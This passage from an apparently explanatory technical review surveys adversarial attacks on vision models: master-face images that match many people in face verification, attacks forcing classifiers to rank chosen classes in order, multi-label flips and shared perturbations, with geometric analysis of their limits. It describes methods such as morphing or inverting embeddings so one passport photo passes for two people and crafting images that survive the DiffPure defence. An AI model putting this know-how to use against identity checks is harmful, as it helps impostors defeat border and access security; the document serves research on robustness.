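The natural objective in that case is the number of targets within the threshold, but it has no useful gradient. A tiny movement of x usually leaves the count unchanged, and any change is a jump by a whole number. In the circle example, the count is two at 31° and three at 37°, but the slope at 31° gives no sign of that increase.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only the scores. It draws a batch of random candidates, ranks them, shifts the range from which it draws toward the best ones, and repeats. Nazari starts near the centroid and runs 1,000 generations of 100 candidates each. To help the search across flat stretches, he adds a small smoothing term. The quantity to minimise, apart from a division by the number of targets, is

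0.99 × (number of targets missed) + 0.01 × (sum of the distances to all targets)

For a handful of targets, the second part only breaks ties. Four distances on a sphere add up to at most 8, so they contribute at most 0.08, while one extra match is worth 0.99. The second part matters more for larger groups. Nazari splits the 5,749 people into nine clusters of about 640 people on average. In a cluster of that size, an increase of 0.15 in the average distance roughly cancels out one extra match.

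The smoothing term can even steer the search away from a full match. In the circle example, the sum of distances is smallest at 10°, so from 31° the term favours moving away from the directions between 37° and 53°, which match all three targets. The search still succeeds if a random candidate lands in that range, because a third match far outweighs the extra distance.

An attacker with several attempts wants a set of points that together match as many people as possible. Paik and colleagues treat this as the maximum coverage problem. They cluster the embeddings to get candidate points, then repeatedly pick the candidate that matches the most people not yet matched. This greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with those candidates. The guarantee doesn't cover the clustering step, which may fail to propose good candidates.

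All these objectives depend only on the distances or cosines between embeddings, so rotating the whole space doesn't change them. Paik and colleagues use this to run the first stage without the model's weights. They buy similarity scores for many pairs of their own photographs and put them in a table S. If the columns of A are the unknown embeddings, then S = AᵀA. A standard factorisation gives a matrix L with LᵀL = S, and L must be a rotated copy of A. The attacker can search for the best points among the rotated embeddings, then reconstruct faces for them using more purchased scores.

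### A majority vote for binary codes

Some image search systems shorten each embedding to a string of bits, called a hash code, because computers can compare such codes quickly. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) find the code with the smallest total Hamming distance to a set of target codes by taking the most common bit at each position. They call this the anchor code.

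| Code | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Distance to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anchor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

Any two targets differ from each other in two positions, but each differs from the anchor in only one. No other code can have fewer total disagreements with the targets, because the anchor takes the majority value at each position, which minimizes the disagreements there.

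This is the centroid objective again, because if the bits are written as +1 and −1, the squared distance between two codes is four times their Hamming distance, and the majority value is the sign of the average. The majority vote has the same weakness as the centroid. Two targets with the code 0000 and one with 1111 produce the anchor 0000, which differs from the third target in all four bits. The code 0011 would differ from each target in only two.

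The second stage needs an adjustment because the network produces each bit by taking the sign of a number, and the sign function is flat except for its jump at zero. Bai and colleagues replace it with the smooth function tanh(αz), where z is the number before rounding. They keep α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, so that the slope doesn't vanish, then raise it in stages to 1.

In the experiments, the targets are nine images of one class, such as cats, and the altered image is the query. The attack is therefore not multi-class, though the vote works just as well on codes from different classes. The attack's score, out of 100, rises as more images of the target class appear at the top of the results. On ImageNet, aiming at the anchor code scored 16 to 20 points higher than aiming at the code of one randomly chosen target image.

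### Searching through an image generator

Latent variable evolution uses an image generator, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm proposes latent vectors, and the system under attack scores the pictures generated from them. The method doesn't use pixel gradients or require a separate choice of point. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for fingerprints. The generator in that paper takes 100 numbers, and the score is how many people's prints the picture matches.

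The attacker needs no access to the matching system's internals, so the method works on commercial fingerprint software. The generator also limits the search to images that look like fingerprints. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face Recognition* (2020) applied the method to faces using StyleGAN, which generates realistic portraits. Plausible faces are harder to produce than plausible fingerprints because people notice flaws in faces more readily.

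But the image's plausibility depends on the generator. Freiberger and colleagues searched the latent space of a general-purpose image decoder, and had to adjust the pixels of an existing picture step by step to get a natural-looking image.

The method is slow. Bontrager and colleagues ran the search for three days per fingerprint. The method can also miss good solutions, since the generator reproduces only part of the variety of real images. In Freiberger and colleagues' test with ten captions, 1,000 gradient steps on unrestricted pixels reached a minimum similarity of about 0.54, while the latent search reached 0.32 after 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each. Freiberger and colleagues attribute the gap to both the lack of gradients and the narrower choice of images.

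Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, turned to latent search after a two-stage attempt failed. They first found nine cluster centres in the 128-dimensional embedding space of the face model Dlib, which together matched about 92% of the people in their collection. They then trained a network to turn embeddings back into pictures. The network worked well on the embeddings of real faces, but Dlib's detector recognised only two of the nine pictures made from the cluster centres as faces, and the best picture matched about 2% of the people.

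They concluded that inverting such points was impractical. Nazari's results suggest that the trained network caused the difficulty, at least for the models he tested, because his method adjusts the pixels of a real photograph and needs no such network. On a FaceNet model that both studies attacked, his nine images matched 50% of the people and theirs matched 44%. He used the looser of his two thresholds for this comparison, which may explain part of the margin.

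## Can a classifier be made to rank any chosen classes first?

An attacker who knows an image classifier's weights can often make it rank chosen classes first. In tests on four standard 1,000-class networks, attacks on three of them could usually put 20 unrelated classes in the top 20 in a chosen order. The 20 classes do not all receive high probabilities, because the probabilities across all classes must sum to 1.

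A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the C logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C))

The class ranked K-th can have at most 1/K of the total probability, because each of the K − 1 classes above it has at least as much. The limit is 20% for the fifth class and 5% for the twentieth, so an attack can't give every chosen class a high probability and can only target their order.

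The order of the top classes can matter in practice. In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) imagine a tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay someone's treatment could make the tool rank "moderate", "low" and "minimal" first, in that order. A list that ran "low", "very high", "minimal" would look odd to a doctor.

### A ranking as a list of inequalities

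In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker chooses K classes, leaving out the correct one, and succeeds only if they fill the first K places in the chosen order. With five classes and the targets 2, 3 and 1, the logits must satisfy

l₂ > l₃
l₃ > l₁
l₁ > l₄
l₁ > l₅

The first two lines put the targets in order, and the last two keep the other classes below the lowest target. Classes 4 and 5 can come in either order. For K targets among C classes, there are K − 1 inequalities of the first kind and C − K of the second, so the total is always C − 1, or 999 for the usual ImageNet classifier.

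Earlier methods replaced the inequalities with a single loss to minimise, which can undo progress. Suppose the target order is 2, 3, 1 and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right order, but class 4 ranks above all of them and class 5 ranks above class 1. One standard loss pushes class 4 down and pulls all three targets up, but has no term that preserves their order. Paniagua and colleagues point out that the next step may therefore produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which puts the right classes on top but in reverse order.

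*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) instead sets a desired probability for every class in advance, with the targets on top in the right order, and adjusts the image until the classifier's output resembles that distribution. It uses the meanings of the labels to set the probabilities of the non-target classes. An exact match would give the right ranking, but the method also has to fit the probabilities of hundreds of classes whose order doesn't matter to the attacker.

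### QuadAttacK

QuadAttacK works with the inequalities directly. The last step of the classifier is linear. Each class i has a weight vector aᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its logit is aᵢ · z + bᵢ, where z is the embedding. The condition l₂ > l₃ then becomes

(a₂ − a₃) · z + b₂ − b₃ > 0

which holds on one side of a flat boundary in the embedding space. All the conditions together mark out a region with flat sides, and finding the point of such a region nearest to a given embedding is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. The attack repeats three steps:

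1. Compute the altered image's current embedding.
2. Find the nearest embedding that satisfies every inequality with a margin of 0.2.
3. Change the pixels by one small step that brings the image's embedding closer to that point while keeping the perturbation small.

The two-stage attacks on face recognition used a fixed target point. QuadAttacK updates the target after every step, which helps because a step may move the embedding off course, leaving it closer to another part of the target region. The extra work makes it slow: on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, Paniagua and colleagues measured about 2.5 steps per second, compared with 32 for distillation.

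A margin of 0.2 between neighbouring logits also makes each target at least 1.22 times as probable as the next. If a point satisfies all the margins for 20 targets, the twentieth therefore has a probability of at most 0.4%, well below the general limit of 5%.

Paniagua and colleagues used one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing only images that all four networks classified correctly. For every K, they drew five random target lists per image. The table gives the mean success rates, with the Euclidean length of the successful perturbations in brackets (pixel values run from 0 to 1).

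| K | Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Distillation | 95% (1.9) | 97% (1.6) | 46% (3.1) | 73% (2.7) |
| 5 | QuadAttacK | 99% (1.6) | 99% (1.5) | 75% (3.0) | 95% (2.0) |
| 10 | Distillation | 10% (5.2) | 51% (4.8) | 0% | 5% (4.0) |
| 10 | QuadAttacK | 99.8% (5.1) | 99.6% (4.6) | 85% (5.1) | 98% (3.8) |
| 15 | Distillation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | QuadAttacK | 94% (6.4) | 98% (6.2) | 71% (6.3) | 93% (5.6) |
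| 20 | Distillation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | QuadAttacK | 25% (7.7) | 92% (7.8) | 60% (8.7) | 75% (7.0) |

The rows for K = 5 used nine settings of the trade-off between success and perturbation size, with 30 steps each, while the other rows used one setting with 60 steps. Because K = 5 had the larger computing budget, the change from K = 5 to K = 10 looks steeper than it would with equal computation.

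The classes in each target list had no common theme. In one example, the attack makes all four networks produce the same top-20 list for a photograph of an agama lizard, beginning with sea cucumber, barrow, odometer and bloodhound.

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a length of 1.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 1 brightness level out of 255, and a length of 7.7 to about 5. Some pixels change more. On ResNet-50, the largest change averaged 3% of the brightness range at K = 5 and 9% at K = 20. Changes above 5% were plainly visible in Wang and colleagues' face images, so some of the longest lists may require visible noise.

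### What limits the length of the list

The limit is partly due to computing time. On DeiT-S with ten targets, QuadAttacK succeeded 20% of the time after 30 steps and 98% after 60. Trying nine trade-off settings for 60 steps each raised success to 99.8% and roughly halved the length of the perturbation. The failures at K = 20 are therefore weak evidence that the missing rankings can't be produced.

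Some rankings may not exist, however. If one class's weight vector and constant lie exactly halfway between those of two other classes, its logit is always the average of theirs, so it can never exceed both. The other two also can't take first and second place, because the halfway class always ranks between them or ties with both.

A linear classifier can't produce every ranking of C classes if its embedding has fewer than C − 1 dimensions, because ranking them freely requires setting C − 1 differences between logits independently. With four classes and a two-dimensional embedding, for example, the boundaries between pairs of classes are six lines, which divide the plane into at most 18 regions, each with a single ranking. Four classes have 24 possible rankings, so at least six of them can't occur.

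ResNet-50 has 2,048 embedding dimensions and DenseNet-121 has 1,024, enough to allow any order of 1,000 classes if the classes' weight vectors are sufficiently independent. ViT-B has 768 and DeiT-S has 384, so for these two models some orders of the full 1,000 classes are impossible for any input. A list of 20 is much less demanding, because it leaves the other 980 classes free. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the results for 20-class lists, since DeiT-S, with the smallest embedding, produced 75% of its lists and ResNet-50, with the largest, produced 25%.

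Whether a region exists for a ranking such as "sea cucumber, barrow, odometer" depends on the last layer's weights, not on where the real examples lie. Even under perfect neural collapse, if the embedding has at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes, the logits can take any values that add up to zero, so every ranking has its own region. The experiments show that small changes to ordinary photographs can reach such regions, but this gives no reason to think that the network confuses real sea cucumbers with real odometers.

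### Attacking through the probabilities alone

QuadAttacK needs access to the classifier's weights, and the images it produces rarely work on a second network. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks a classifier whose weights are hidden but which returns the probability of every class. The K target classes must fill the top K places, but they can appear in any order, unlike in QuadAttacK.

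The attack adds small random patterns to the image and records how each one changes the targets' probabilities. It then estimates the gradient as a weighted sum of the patterns, giving more weight to those that raise the probabilities of more targets. Suppose three targets have probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One pattern changes these to 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, and another to 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest value by the same amount, but the first gets more weight because it raises all three.

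Once the targets fill the top K, the attack moves back towards the original image until it reaches the edge of the region where the targets still fill those places. It then follows that edge to points closer to the original. Reza and colleagues compared it on ResNet-50, with perturbations of length 4 or less, with Square Attack, an established method that they adapted to handle several targets.

| Targets | GSBA^K, 5,000 queries | GSBA^K, 40,000 queries | Square Attack, 40,000 queries |
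|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | 17% | 92% | 52% |
| 3 | 8% | 79% | 32% |
| 4 | 4% | 63% | 20% |

Besides being unordered, these targets are also easier than QuadAttacK's random lists because Reza and colleagues took each set from the classifier's own top K for some real photograph. The classifier therefore already ranked those classes together for at least one natural image. The ImageNet results don't show clearly how much this helps, but a smaller test on a 20-class collection gives some idea. With the same length limit and 40,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 83% of 100 images when the targets were the two wrong classes that the classifier already considered most likely. It succeeded on 53% with two random classes, and also on 53% with the two least likely classes.

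### Labels that do not compete

The limit of 1/K no longer applies when each label has its own yes/no output. The attacker can then target ten false labels, each with a probability above one half. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a white-box attack that suits such classifiers because it treats all the outputs together.

JMA also deals with a weakness of choosing the nearest point in the embedding or output space. That point may not be the one that takes the smallest pixel change to reach. Suppose a pixel change of length 1 moves the output by 10 in one direction but only by 1 in another. Reaching a target 3 units away in the first direction takes a pixel change of length 0.3, while reaching one only 1 unit away in the second takes a change of length 1.

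To find the cheapest point, JMA approximates the network near the image as linear. A small pixel change δ then moves the outputs by Jδ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each pixel. The shortest δ that moves the outputs by d has the squared length

‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

JMA minimises this quantity over all movements d that give the desired labels. The constraints are again linear, so this is another quadratic program. If the network is too nonlinear for the result to work, the attack takes a small step in the direction found and recomputes J.

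Tondi and colleagues tested the JMA attack on VOC2012, a collection of 11,530 photographs with 20 object labels. They counted a success only when all 20 labels were as intended. Against the network InceptionV3, JMA succeeded on 95% of the images when it had to flip five random labels and on nearly 90% when it had to flip ten. When it had to flip all 20, it succeeded on 26% and changed about 68% of the labels on average. The strongest rival attack never flipped all 20. In one of the ten-label examples, JMA removes the label "car" from a photograph of a car and adds person, cat, cow, dog, sheep, bike, chair, potted plant and monitor.

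The JMA attack flipped ten chosen labels on every test image for three networks, including one built on CLIP, but InceptionV3 was harder to attack. JMA also flipped ten chosen labels on every test image in two datasets, one with 80 labels and the other with 81.

The random label combinations show that an attack can reach regions without real examples. There are 184,756 ways to flip ten of a photograph's 20 labels, but VOC2012's 11,530 photographs can contain at most 11,530 different combinations, so more than nine in ten of the possible targets have no real example in the dataset. An older method, LOTS, can't be used for these combinations because, unlike JMA, it needs real images that have the desired labels so that it can copy their average output.

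### One perturbation, many images and many classes

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, adds one perturbation to many images so that the classifier assigns each image its own chosen class. The same perturbation might make the classifier label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. Each altered image still has a single top class, so these are not multi-class adversarial examples, but they test how freely an attacker can combine target classes.

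Fort averages the usual classification loss over all the images, each with its own target class, and adjusts the shared perturbation to reduce that average. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and images 224 pixels square, 200 steps were enough to hit every target in batches of up to about 160 images. In larger batches, more images hit their targets in total but some missed, probably because the average favoured the easier images. The perturbations were larger than the 8 brightness levels that researchers commonly allow.

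A related experiment applies one perturbation to a picture of an airplane at strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The classifier assigns the picture to a different class at each strength, and all five classes were chosen in advance.

Fort uses a toy model to estimate how finely the classifier divides the space of images. Suppose that N small regions surround each image, each with a random one of the C classes. A perturbation that takes one image into its target class has a 1/C chance of doing the same for any other image, and it works for all n with a probability of about 1/Cⁿ. For one of N candidates to succeed, N must be at least Cⁿ, so

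N ≈ Cⁿ

where n is now the largest number of images that one perturbation can handle. With 1,000 classes and n = 100, this is 10³⁰⁰. Fort gives the estimate only as a rough order of magnitude, a number with on the order of a hundred digits.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that regions are placed at random, so the number of regions can't be inferred from the number of images alone. If the network were instead linear near each image, with a different linear function for each, every image would have at most 1,000 regions around it, one per class. Under the toy model, a perturbation could then steer only one image. But a perturbation has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and setting all the logit differences of one image uses up 999 of them, so a single perturbation could in general steer 150 images if it could be arbitrarily large.

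The number of adjustable pixel values quadruples when the resolution doubles, but Fort's successes rose by only a roughly constant amount with each doubling, so the number of values doesn't fully explain the results either. His experiments firmly establish that one perturbation can meet a hundred or more separate requirements, but the estimated number of regions is much less certain.

Fort replaced the photographs with random noise of the same average brightness and contrast, and the attack worked equally well. Noise belongs to no class, so the attack can't be easy because it starts among crowded real examples. He also trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, one with the correct labels and one with the labels randomly shuffled. The network with shuffled labels was easier to attack and allowed more simultaneous targets. Shuffling mixes the members of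 each class with those of the others, so mixed classes do seem to make a network more vulnerable. But the network with correct labels was vulnerable too, so a successful attack doesn't reveal which kind of training data the network had. Finally, he averaged the logits of up to ten separately trained networks. The more networks he combined, the fewer images one perturbation could handle, which suggests that many of the regions are specific to a single network.

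### Larger images and chosen classes

Fort found that higher resolution helped the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank images from three collections (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. Using four architectures and four levels of defence, they trained 192 networks, one for each combination of collection, image size, architecture and defence level.

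They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. From the smallest image size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, even for the most robust network at each size. Attacks on larger images are therefore easier to hide. But the largest images have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest, and the total length of the perturbation rose in all three collections, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds.

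Making a classifier output a chosen wrong class takes a larger change to the input than making it output any wrong class at all. The next table shows the mean squared change for a chosen class, averaged over target classes, divided by the change needed for any wrong class.

| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
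| Food | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| AI-generated pictures | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

These are ratios of squares, so a value of 4 means a perturbation twice as long. The ratio fell for seeds and food but ended higher for the AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise, because the changes for those pictures are so small. For the hardest target class, the ratio at 400 pixels was between 3.2 and 6.5. In practice, every target class could be reached from every starting class.

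The study also proves that the relative extra cost vanishes as images grow, under two assumptions: every class's region fills at least a fixed share of the space of possible images, and real images of a class are not packed too densely in any one place. The proof relies on a general property of high-dimensional cubes, that most points lie close to any region that isn't extremely small. To reach a region with share V, the extra distance is about

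√(ln(1/V) / π)

This formula applies to any region, so it also roughly estimates the extra distance needed to reach a long ranking. For one class out of 1,000 with an average share, the extra distance is 1.5. About 8 × 10⁵⁹ ordered lists of 20 classes are possible, yet the extra distance for one with an average share is only 6.6. A region can therefore be extremely small and still not be far away, which is consistent with QuadAttacK's success with long lists.

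The formula is only suggestive for real photographs, because the second assumption fails. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and estimated its volume at several resolutions. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, so real classes occupy a tiny and shrinking part of the space. The researchers did not test how well the classes are separated, which they consider generally intractable for real images. They also leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from high-dimensional geometry, how real images are distributed, or network design.

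## Can one face image pass as several chosen people?

One image can often match everyone on a short list of known people, because face verification doesn't rank targets against each other as a classifier does. In the simplest case, a passport photo of B also matches A, so both can travel on the same passport.

### Two people in one image

*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* compares three ways of making such an image. The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs from 993 people photographed from the front. Each person had one photograph for making the image and a second, "live" one for testing it. An attack succeeded only if the image matched the live photographs of both people. The matching threshold allowed 1 false match in 1,000, in line with guidelines from the European border agency Frontex.

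Gallery search looks through 2.8 million real photographs and uses, unedited, the one whose embedding is closest to both people's. Morphing finds 68 landmarks on each face, cuts both pictures into triangles with the landmarks as corners, moves each triangle to its average position and blends the colours. It needs no face recognition network. Inversion takes the point halfway between the two embeddings and feeds it to a neural network trained to turn embeddings back into faces.

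| Method | SENet128 | SENet256 | LtNet256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery search | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Morphing | 37% | 44% | 66% |
| Inversion | 77% | 71% | 54% |

Gallery search and inversion used SENet128's embeddings, so the other two columns show how well their images work against a different network. SENet256 shares most of its training with SENet128, while LtNet256 has a different architecture. Against LtNet256, morphing does better than inversion. Tightening the threshold to 1 false match in 100,000 cut inversion's success rate against SENet128 from 77% to 11%, but it also cut the share of genuine pairs that the network accepted from 83% to 53%.

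Gallery search does badly because hardly any real faces lie near the halfway point, where the two acceptance regions overlap. If a stranger's photograph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching A and, independently, the same chance of matching B, one photograph in a million matches both. The gallery's 2.8 million photographs show only 8,631 people, and pictures of the same person tend to land in the same area, so the gallery gives fewer independent chances of a match than its size suggests. The researchers estimate that it would need about a billion faces to succeed half the time.

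By the study's calculations, an ideal attack image, with an embedding exactly halfway between those of the two people's first photographs, would succeed about 95% of the time on these controlled photographs but only about 40% on varied pictures from the web. The halfway point is about 45 degrees from each person's first photograph. If a live photograph is 50 degrees from the first one, in an unrelated direction, it is 63 degrees from the halfway point. With two targets, the variation among each person's own pictures limits the attacker.

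An attacker can also choose a partner who is easier to match. When the researchers considered only the more similar half of the pairs, morphing's success rate against LtNet256 rose from 66% to 77%. The UniID attack of Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also starts by selecting suitable attackers. An insider then enrols while wearing an adversarial patch, so the system stores a "universal identity", and all the selected attackers can later pass as the insider without a disguise.

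### Other photographs and other systems

Wang and colleagues' multi-task attack lowers the average distance to all the targets. Their measurements closely fit the right-angle geometry, in which the cosine for two targets should be the single-target value divided by √2. They report dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1, which the table converts to cosines as 1 minus twice the dissimilarity.

| Model | Threshold | Cosine with one target | Cosine with each of two | Expected for two |
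|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| InsightFace (ArcFace) | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| CurricularFace | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

When the attacker had the stored photographs, the images matched both targets every time. Against other photographs of the same people, they matched both 89–92% of the time, compared with 93–99% for a single target. But Wang and colleagues used loose thresholds, set where false matches and false rejections are equally common. The resulting false match rate is 1.2% to 6.2%, at least 12 times the Frontex level.

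The attack's main addition is that its targets can belong to different systems. It divides the distance in each system by that system's threshold, so strict and lenient systems count equally. An image aimed at the same person in two systems matched other photographs of that person 92–94% of the time in each. The same method can treat a defence as another system. DiffPure, which is meant to remove perturbations from an image before recognition, cut an ordinary attack's success rate to 5%, but an image designed to withstand DiffPure succeeded 98% of the time.

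### People to match and people to avoid

An image that matches the chosen people may still be inadequate if it also matches someone it shouldn't. Nazari and colleagues mention a company that allegedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because the lawyer's firm represented clients who were suing the company. Someone in that position would want to avoid matching their own stored photograph, and perhaps their colleagues' too.

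The attack therefore takes two lists, one of people to match and one of people to avoid. It scores a candidate point as 0.9 times how badly it misses the first list minus 0.1 times how badly it misses the second. The attack splits the first list into ten clusters, finds a point for each, and makes one image per point. The table gives the share of each list matched by at least one of the ten images on FaceNet, averaged over five runs. The attacker wants the first figure in each cell to be high and the second to be low.

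| People to match | No one to avoid | 100 to avoid | 2,500 to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% / 13% | 65% / 5% |
| 500 | 65% | 62% / 24% | 41% / 17% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 61% / 34% | 41% / 26% |
| 2,500 | 62% | 60% / 47% | 51% / 43% |

The top row is a weak test, because ten images can cover ten people with one match each. With 100 people, each image has to match at least seven on average. The match threshold is a distance of 1.055, or a cosine similarity of 0.44. At that threshold, one image can match at most five people whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. Clustering can exceed that limit by grouping people who resemble each other.

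Avoidance works poorly for long lists. Ten images made to match 2,500 people, with no one to avoid, also matched 57% of 2,500 others. Setting the attack to avoid that many people only lowers the figure to about 43%.

Many of the unwanted matches arise when the attack converts its chosen points in the embedding space into images. With 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid, the points matched 8% of the people to avoid, but the images matched 30%. When the search added a safety margin, keeping 3% further from the people to avoid than the threshold required, the images matched only 3% of them, but the share of intended targets matched also fell, from 55% to 42%.

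### The Joint-Threshold test

An attacker using one image instead of ten needs a single embedding that matches everyone. Nazari's Joint-Threshold test checks how often such an embedding exists for randomly chosen people. It draws N people from the 5,749 in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection, with one photograph each, and searches for the embedding that matches as many of them as possible. N runs from 2 to 40, with five draws for each value. Because the group's embeddings may be scattered, the test also splits the group into up to five clusters, searches from each, and keeps the embedding that matches the most people in the whole group.

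Nazari ran the test on six models: ArcFace, CosFace, two versions of AdaFace and two of FaceNet. He used his strictest setting for every model, combining the RetinaFace face detector with the threshold that produced no false matches. For groups of two, three and four, the search found a point that matched everyone in the group nearly every time, on every model. Five draws is a small sample, and even five successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. But a rate that low is unlikely because the results agree across models and group sizes.

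He also used ArcFace to turn such points into photographs. Like the Hinton photograph, altered pictures of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li each matched all four Beatles. With other source faces and a second target group, made up of scientists, the success rate ranged from 25% to 100%, depending on the pairing and the perturbation budget.

These failures probably come from the difficulty of finding pixels that produce a suitable embedding, because the embedding doesn't have to be very close to the shared point for four people. If the four people's embeddings are at right angles to each other, an image's embedding can be up to 44 degrees from that point, in a direction unrelated to the four, and still match them all at ArcFace's threshold. For seven people, the limit is only 18 degrees.

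### How much of the result needs crowding

Nazari takes the test as evidence of dense regions in the embedding space, an "irreducible floor" of vulnerability that only changes to the models can remove. He argues that in a well-separated space, one point could match only one person, which is half of a pair or a quarter of a group of four. He compares the results with this ceiling of 1/N for a group of N people, which he calls the theoretical maximum on the project page, *Masterface Attacks* (Nazari, 2026).

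The ceiling holds only if no two acceptance regions overlap, which is impossible for three or more people at ArcFace's strict threshold. A fairer comparison assumes that people's embeddings are at right angles to each other. The next table shows the share of such a group that one point can match. It also shows the lowest average cosine between group members at which one point could match everyone in a group. The table uses Nazari's distance thresholds of 1.132 for ArcFace and 0.958 for the FaceNet model trained on CASIA.

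| N | 1/N | Right angles, ArcFace | Right angles, FaceNet | Average cosine to match all, ArcFace | Average cosine to match all, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | −0.74 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 25% | 100% | 75% | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 14% | 100% | 43% | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 10% | 70% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 5% | 35% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
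| 40 | 2.5% | 18% | 8% | 0.11 | 0.27 |

For ArcFace, the results for two, three and four people can be explained without density. A shared point for four people would be impossible on these grounds only if their average cosine were below −0.16, or about 99 degrees, and random people aren't spread that widely. The same is true of CosFace, which has the same threshold, and of the two AdaFace models, whose thresholds are looser.

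FaceNet is different. Three people at right angles can share a point at a cosine of 0.58, just above the threshold of 0.54, but four can only reach 0.50. If the search nearly always succeeded for four, the people in those groups must have had an average cosine of at least 0.06. That is evidence of some resemblance beyond right angles, though only a little, since it corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. (Nazari's list of thresholds does not include the second FaceNet model.)

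The earlier paper *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* had already explained geometrically that two-person images succeed because different people are almost always close to right angles apart and the threshold has to be only slightly smaller than a right angle. Nazari and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment on FaceNet. They tried to match one to ten random people with a single image, found that the share of matches fell as the number of people grew, and inferred that the embeddings are not concentrated in one region. Right angles alone produce both a high share for small groups and a falling share for larger ones, so neither result can settle whether the embeddings are concentrated in one region.

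The attack is equally useful to a criminal under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Nazari calls for training methods that limit density, but spreading people out more evenly would do little to protect groups of two to four if they are already at right angles to each other. A stricter threshold would help, because no point can match four people at right angles when the threshold is above 0.50, or two when it is above 0.71. Training would have to bring each person's own photographs closer together to make such thresholds usable.

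In practice, thresholds may well be looser than in the test. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) give a cosine threshold of 0.24 for ArcFace at 1 false match in 1,000 on the same collection of faces, compared with 0.36 in Nazari's strict setting. At 0.24, one point can match 17 people whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other.

### Larger groups and the missing control

Larger groups could provide evidence of crowding, but only if coverage exceeds what embeddings at right angles to each other would allow. Nazari reports that coverage for ArcFace is still well above 1/N at 40 people. At that size, 1/N is only 2.5%, while embeddings at right angles would already give 18%, so exceeding 1/N is not enough to show crowding.

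Even 18% is too low as a baseline, because the search can choose the people whose embeddings happen to lie closest together. For one point to match ten people at ArcFace's threshold, their embeddings need an average pairwise cosine of only about 0.03, and there are almost 850 million ways to choose ten people from 40. A rough count suggests that if 40 embeddings were scattered at random in 512 dimensions, the best point would match nine or ten of them, or about a quarter.

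One image may well match more real faces than that. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of people who share an attribute, such as gender or race, lie in the same part of the sphere, which they call an attributed subsphere. They used this structure to generate faces that fooled Amazon's commercial face comparison service more than 93% of the time, after a single query of 100 images. A random group of 40 is likely to include many people who share such an attribute, and a point shifted towards their part of the sphere could match more of them than chance would allow.

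Nazari proposes measuring security by the largest N at which one embedding matches N random people more than half the time. In the same baseline case, where a model places everyone exactly at right angles to one another, the score would be 7 at ArcFace's strict threshold and 17 at a threshold of 0.24. The score therefore depends heavily on the threshold as well as on the arrangement of faces.

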